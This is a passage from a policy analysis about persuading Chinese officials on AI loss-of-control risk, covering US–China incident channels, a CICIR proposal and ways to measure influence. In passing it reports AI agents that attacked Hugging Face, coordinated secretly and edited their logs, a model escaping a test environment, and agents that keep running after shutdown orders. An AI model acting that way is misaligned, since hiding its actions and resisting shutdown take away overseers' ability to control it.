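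Security officials can also get a warning to the top quickly. Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi's chief of staff, holds positions in both the national security commission and the Party commission above the CAC. The Asia Society expects threat assessments from those systems to reach the leadership fast. A research institute's paper on shutdown tests might take months to get there.

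Governments would probably also need their intelligence services to verify any agreement. The arms treaties that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972 relied on spy satellites and other "national technical means", and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. If Beijing agreed to limit large training runs, it would want the MSS to check whether American companies were complying. If the ministry had no part in the negotiations, it could easily tell Xi that the Americans were cheating.

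Secret work can produce something others can use. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has tested models built by Anthropic in a Top Secret environment to find out whether they could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The two organisations then built classifiers to block such help, and they are sharing the method with other developers while keeping the dangerous details secret. Shutdown tests could work in a similar way, although a company that admitted it could not shut down its own model would reveal more about its product.

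A visitor who accepts this case can still ask China to separate the technical work from enforcement. A technical body could define an incident, run the tests and keep the reports. The police or the MSS could have the power to force a shutdown and access to the information needed for it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that existing AI safety institutions might house the technical staff for a US–China incident channel. He thinks both countries must first require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree when to notify each other. He also said the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how it protects sensitive information, which gives the security services a legitimate role.

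This separation might not last. A security ministry that learns of an interesting report can usually obtain it, regardless of formal reporting lines. The separation would still give engineers a place to report first, and at least one other body would have a copy.

### CICIR and the proposal for a common vocabulary

Evidence from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the think tank affiliated with the MSS, is the hardest to fit into a simple warning about security services. On 30 September 2026, less than three weeks after Chen's article, the South China Morning Post reported a proposal by Liu Chong, who directs a CICIR centre on technology and strategy. Newspim, a South Korean news agency, summarises the newspaper's report in detail.

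Liu wants the United States and China to start with a shared understanding of AI risks. The two countries would not need the same industrial policy, and they would not have to share core technology or model parameters. Governments, companies and researchers would instead agree on terms and standards for three questions:

- When does an AI system's independent action become dangerous autonomy?
- What behaviour by a model counts as a security incident?
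- At what point should a developer slow or halt training because the risk has grown?

The last question goes further than anything in Chen's article, which set no limit on how capable Chinese systems may become. Liu also wants both countries to keep a minimum framework for managing AI risks even if their competition gets worse. Newspim's summary contains nothing about threats to the Party. An expert close to the security services has proposed much of what a foreign visitor would hope for, apparently without using the regime-security argument.

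He doubts that fixed "red lines" can work, because the technology changes too fast for anyone to mark a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He prefers a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. This is sensible, since a test written for this year's models may be useless next year. But an adjustable threshold is easier to avoid. A government that doesn't want to stop a training run can say that the danger has not yet reached the agreed level. A ban on self-copying leaves less room for argument.

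Parts of the proposal suit Beijing. Liu says that American companies should lead in disclosing risks because many of the most advanced American models are closed. He also wants governments to turn mature safety techniques into public goods, which would help the country that is behind. A rule for halting training would, for now, probably affect American developers first. These advantages don't make the proposal insincere, since American proposals usually suit America and a shared threshold would eventually apply to Chinese laboratories too.

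Others at CICIR hold similar views to Liu's. According to Concordia AI, an essay the think tank published in May 2026 warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that China and the United States could notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Li also criticised treating everything as a security matter (泛安全化), though the criticism was aimed at Washington.

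Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made the same criticism in terms that apply to both governments. She wrote on 14 May that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating activities such as scientific exchange or the movement of talent as security matters. Twelve days later, Bloomberg reported the travel limits on private AI staff.

CICIR's scholars may have more freedom than the ministry's officers, or the MSS may be using them to test an idea it could later disown. They may also want to learn what American experts consider dangerous, which would be valuable intelligence. These explanations could all be true, and a visitor can't tell from one article how much each contributes. She should assume that whatever she says at CICIR may reach the MSS. That is a reason to go if she wants the ministry to understand loss of control, and she can prepare her remarks with the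 ministry in mind. She should leave out technical details that would help a hacker and anything a Chinese engineer told her in private.

She can also test the proposal with two real cases, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3's escape from the British test environment. If only the American case counts as a security incident under Liu's vocabulary, the two countries don't yet share one. If he applies the same definition to both, she could ask what the developer should have done next and whether training should have stopped.

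### Signs that security involvement is helping or harming

Most of these signs are visible to someone who meets the same Chinese institutions over a year or two.

| What to watch | Sign of help | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Technical testers receive them, and a public summary appears | Reports go only to a security ministry, and institutes stop publishing tests |
| Causes of failure | Investigators sometimes name a mistake by a Chinese developer | They always find a foreign hand |
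| Meetings | A security official comes with engineers and discusses how to stop a system | The official comes instead of the engineers |
| Emergency powers | An agency rehearses a shutdown of a Chinese model | It uses its powers only against foreign products or users |
| Researchers | Company engineers get permission to travel, or can at least speak by video | They stop attending both kinds of meeting |

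An official finding that a Chinese developer was at fault would be especially informative, because a security service that only wanted to blame foreigners would have no reason to publish it. A shutdown drill would also be good evidence, provided it dealt with an agent that keeps running after an order to stop.

Researchers' absences are easier to notice but harder to interpret, since the travel limits exist mainly to protect technology. If an engineer cannot fly to London, the government may be afraid of losing him to an American company. If he also declines a video call about published research, or a colleague removes a paper on shutdown failures from her website, fear of discussing the subject is a more likely explanation than protecting technology. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backed China's AI safety association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, so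 a sudden retreat from them would also suggest that its priorities had changed.

A single sign proves little, and a ministry can stage some signs that it is helping. For example, it can bring an engineer to a meeting and forbid him to say anything useful. A visitor can compare what the engineer says with what his institute published before the ministry became involved. If the institute used to report how AI agents failed and now only praises the authorities' response, she has a reason to take her next proposal to a different institution. She should not press the engineer to explain the change, because he could get into trouble for answering, and the law may not make clear in advance which answers are secret.

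## Judging whether the argument worked

A visitor who follows Chinese AI policy for a year after her meeting will almost certainly find something that looks like success, such as a leader's speech about human control or a ministry's new rules for AI agents. She then has to judge how much it proves and whether it would have happened without her.

### A scale of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Beside each result is a failure that she could mistake for it.

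| Result | What should count | The failure it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| An official repeats the point | Without prompting, he raises AI that ignores orders and could displace the Party | He talks about deepfakes and rumours |
| An authoritative text names autonomous AI as a danger | A law, Party document or leader's speech describes the danger with no human culprit behind it | The text blames hostile forces, or only foreign models |
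| A domestic rule requires testing or shutdown | A laboratory that fails the test cannot release the system or keep it running | The rule tests what a chatbot says about politics |
| The state reports incidents abroad | Beijing warns another government about a Chinese system | It complains about foreign systems and never reports its own |
| The state accepts limits it would otherwise refuse | It delays a leading Chinese system and lets others check | It signs limits that bind only its rivals |

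The results are roughly in order of how much a government gives up to produce them. It gives up almost nothing by making a speech, while a testing rule delays products, and a warning about a Chinese system reveals to Washington where China is weak. An official who doubts the whole argument may still take the easiest steps out of politeness.

Even the first result is harder to achieve than it looks. An official who says that humans must control AI is repeating what Xi Jinping has said several times. For the statement to count, the official would have to say that the Party could lose power because of uncontrolled AI.

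To interpret the last result, we need to know what Beijing would have refused without the argument. A country that is behind in AI may gladly sign a cap on the largest training runs if it isn't doing any that large.

### The May agreement and the September summit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and both governments described what they had agreed on AI. These talks are a good test of how the scale works, although nobody has shown that the regime-security argument played any part in them.

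After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope, according to Concordia AI. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a concern about misuse. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington had hinted at something broader when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

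Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which guardrails, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". These remarks do not meet even the standard in the first row of the table, because neither government had named loss of control as the subject.

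Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports. (The ministry apparently did not count Geneva.)

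Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that chip export controls did not come up in the New York discussion. This was a change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegates had turned to them almost at once. But Beijing still wanted looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests that week.

Beijing accepted the alert proposal within days. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments after the Washington summit. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by November 2026" where the Chinese one says "in November 2026".

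The leaders' own remarks differed much more. On the morning of 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi said beside him that AI development must always stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Both statements could be true if Beijing wanted human control without negotiated limits. But anyone who read only Trump's summary would have missed Xi's concern, which is a good reason to distrust one-sided accounts such as Musk's.

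When the summit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that there are two kinds of incident: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The incident channel could eventually produce the fourth result on the scale, but only if it covers the first kind. Warnings about attackers alone would not show whether Beijing fears losing control of its own systems.

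### What November produced

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had hoped the two governments would exchange testing methods as well as incident warnings. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

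The Chinese account is more cautious. Trump announced an agreement, but according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi described what the two sides should do about AI's risks. The paper's later report, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), mentions joint safeguards only as something Trump said.

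Bessent gave two versions of the agreement on military AI in one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council researcher, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The first version would seriously limit that effort, while the second would barely affect it. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

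It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. No public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by 28 November, and neither government appears to have published any testing methods or alert thresholds. Bessent attended the Shenzhen meeting, so the two sides may have counted it as the session. They may also have met privately, or the session may have been delayed again, as it was in the summer.

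The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, had published its own test in advance. In Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, it listed five things they should produce:

- an emergency channel;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI;
- a working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting;
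- a joint declaration that both countries would share research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the presidents about loss of control.

By late November the two governments had agreed to the channel and set a month for more talks, though not explicitly about slowing development. There was no public sign of the other three.

Beijing had clearly reached the second result on the scale with the 2024 safety framework, before any of these meetings. It had partly reached the third with the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents. It had promised something like the fourth, but there is no public evidence that either government has sent a warning yet. The military understanding might count towards the fifth if someone wrote down the stricter version.

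### Other reasons for Beijing's concern

Chinese officials talked about losing control of AI more often in 2026 than before. At least four causes could explain this even if no foreigner had mentioned the Party's survival. We would expect each cause to make officials express more concern at a different time and in different words.

| Possible cause | When concern should rise | Wording to expect |
|---|---|---|
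| Anthropic's Mythos model | From April 2026 | Hacking, software flaws, dangerous tools in the wrong hands |
| The Hugging Face attack | From late July 2026 | Agents that exceed their permissions and hide what they did |
| China's position behind the United States | When the gap widens or chip limits tighten | Equal rules, access to technology, no monopoly |
| Advice from Chinese scientists | Gradually, from before 2026 | Testing, monitoring, incident reports |
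| The regime-security argument | After officials hear it | Loss of control as a threat to Party rule |

Anthropic's Mythos model is the best explanation for the May agreement. Anthropic described the model in early April and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It found nearly 300 in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. A CICIR essay published during the May summit used the model as an example of why AI risk had become a global issue, and Chen Yixin named it in September.

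But a Chinese official could fear Mythos as a rival's weapon simply because an American company had it, without fearing that anyone would lose control of it. Mythos also cannot explain why, even before April, some Chinese experts wanted talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue in January, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February.

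The Hugging Face attack is much closer to loss of control, but the dates don't fit a link to Xi's speech on that subject the same month. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July, three days after Xi's speech on 17 July.

The attack does fit later texts. The independent investigators found that the agents had coordinated secretly and edited their activity logs, and Hu Naying's October article describes similar behaviour. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has argued that honestly showing China what Americans observe is "a huge way to influence" it. If she is right, the incident influenced China more than any warning about the Party could have.

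Beijing set the conditions it did because China was behind the United States. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition". A government that feared American restrictions would want that distinction settled first. Remler said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", so the model may have made officials more willing to talk by showing them how far behind they were.

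This explanation doesn't fit Geneva well, because China was behind in 2024 too and its delegates called the danger academic, though the gap may have grown since then. Chip limits probably affected how warmly Xi received Trump more than what he said about AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Washington had tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But Xi's line about human control was almost the same in July, September and November, so the new limits did not noticeably change what he said about AI.

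Chinese scientists are the most likely source of the technical content. They were warning about loss of control well before 2026, and on 12 May Xiao Qian suggested a way for the Chinese and American governments to communicate about AI incidents, four months before the governments agreed to one. The Americans made the formal proposal, so advice from her and her colleagues may at most help explain why Beijing accepted it. Scientists also explain events like Mythos to officials, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the events.

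### Whether anything isolates the regime-security argument

No public evidence does. No official text seems to treat uncontrolled AI itself as a threat to political security.

The Center for American Progress comes close to claiming that the Party already sees uncontrolled AI as a threat to its rule. It argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten Party rule, so Beijing would have a selfish reason to ask how American laboratories prevent one. It then writes that Xi seems to be "paying attention to exactly this concern" and quotes his July call for AI to be controllable, but the quoted words don't mention the Party. The reasoning is plausible, and the think tank qualifies part of it with "if true", but it is still an American inference about what Xi ought to fear.

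If a leaked memo confirmed the inference that Xi privately worries about AI ending Party rule, it would show that the Party has the motive the regime-security argument appeals to, but not that a foreigner gave Xi the idea. A politician who has spent his career protecting the Party could easily think of it himself.

Crediting a foreign speaker with persuading an official would require either a record of where the official got the idea or a comparison with similar officials who never heard the argument. Such records are secret, and a comparison is difficult because Mythos and the Hugging Face attack reached every ministry at about the same time. For example, a visitor who made the argument in August might well have believed she had caused Xi's call for human control in September, even though he had used the same words in July.

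Her own record would not be enough to show whether the argument worked either. The experiment with letters to Chinese counties needed hundreds of letters in each group to detect a modest difference, and nobody gets hundreds of comparable meetings with ministers.

### A record to make before the meeting

She can still avoid fooling herself. Before she travels, she could write a page that covers the following:

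1. **Starting point.** What the official and his institution have already said about loss of control, with dates. Anything they repeat afterwards counts for nothing.
2. **Wording.** The exact sentence she plans to use. If she presents the Party-survival argument and new test results in the same meeting, she won't know which one mattered.
3. **Result.** One thing this listener could bring about, with a deadline, such as a rule within twelve months that agents must pass an independent shutdown test.
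4. **Failure.** What would count against the argument, such as an incident rule that covers political speech, or an official statement that only foreign models are dangerous.
5. **Other causes.** Events that could produce the same result. She adds to this list as they happen.
6. **Odds.** How likely the result is if the argument persuades him, and how likely it is anyway.

The odds matter most, and the easiest way to work them out is to imagine many meetings. Suppose she expects the argument to persuade the official in 20 meetings out of 100. That figure and the other percentages here are invented.

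| Result within a year | If persuaded | If not | Chance he was persuaded, given the result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| He says AI must stay under human control | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| His ministry requires shutdown tests | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| An official text calls loss of control a threat to political security, with no enemy behind it | 10% | 1% | 71% |

Out of 100 such meetings, 20 would persuade him and 80 wouldn't. A new rule on shutdown tests would follow 6 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, so if he issues one, the chance that the meeting persuaded him is 6 in 14, or 43%. His sentence about human control barely moves her estimate from 20%, because he would probably have said it anyway.

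Suppose a Chinese AI agent shuts down a hospital a month after her visit. The ministry might then require tests in 40% of cases where she had persuaded the official and 30% of cases where she hadn't. By the same rule, the chance that her argument worked would be 25%, down from 43%. She should make this correction even if the official thanks her for the idea.

If no rule appears, her estimate falls only from 20% to about 16%, because most officials who were persuaded would also fail to get one within a year. She should decide in advance how many such results would make her stop using the argument, or she could keep excusing them indefinitely.

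She should give a dated copy to a colleague who will not attend and let that person judge the outcome. The copy should leave out the official's name, because a note saying he might come to believe AI could end Party rule would endanger him if anyone found it.
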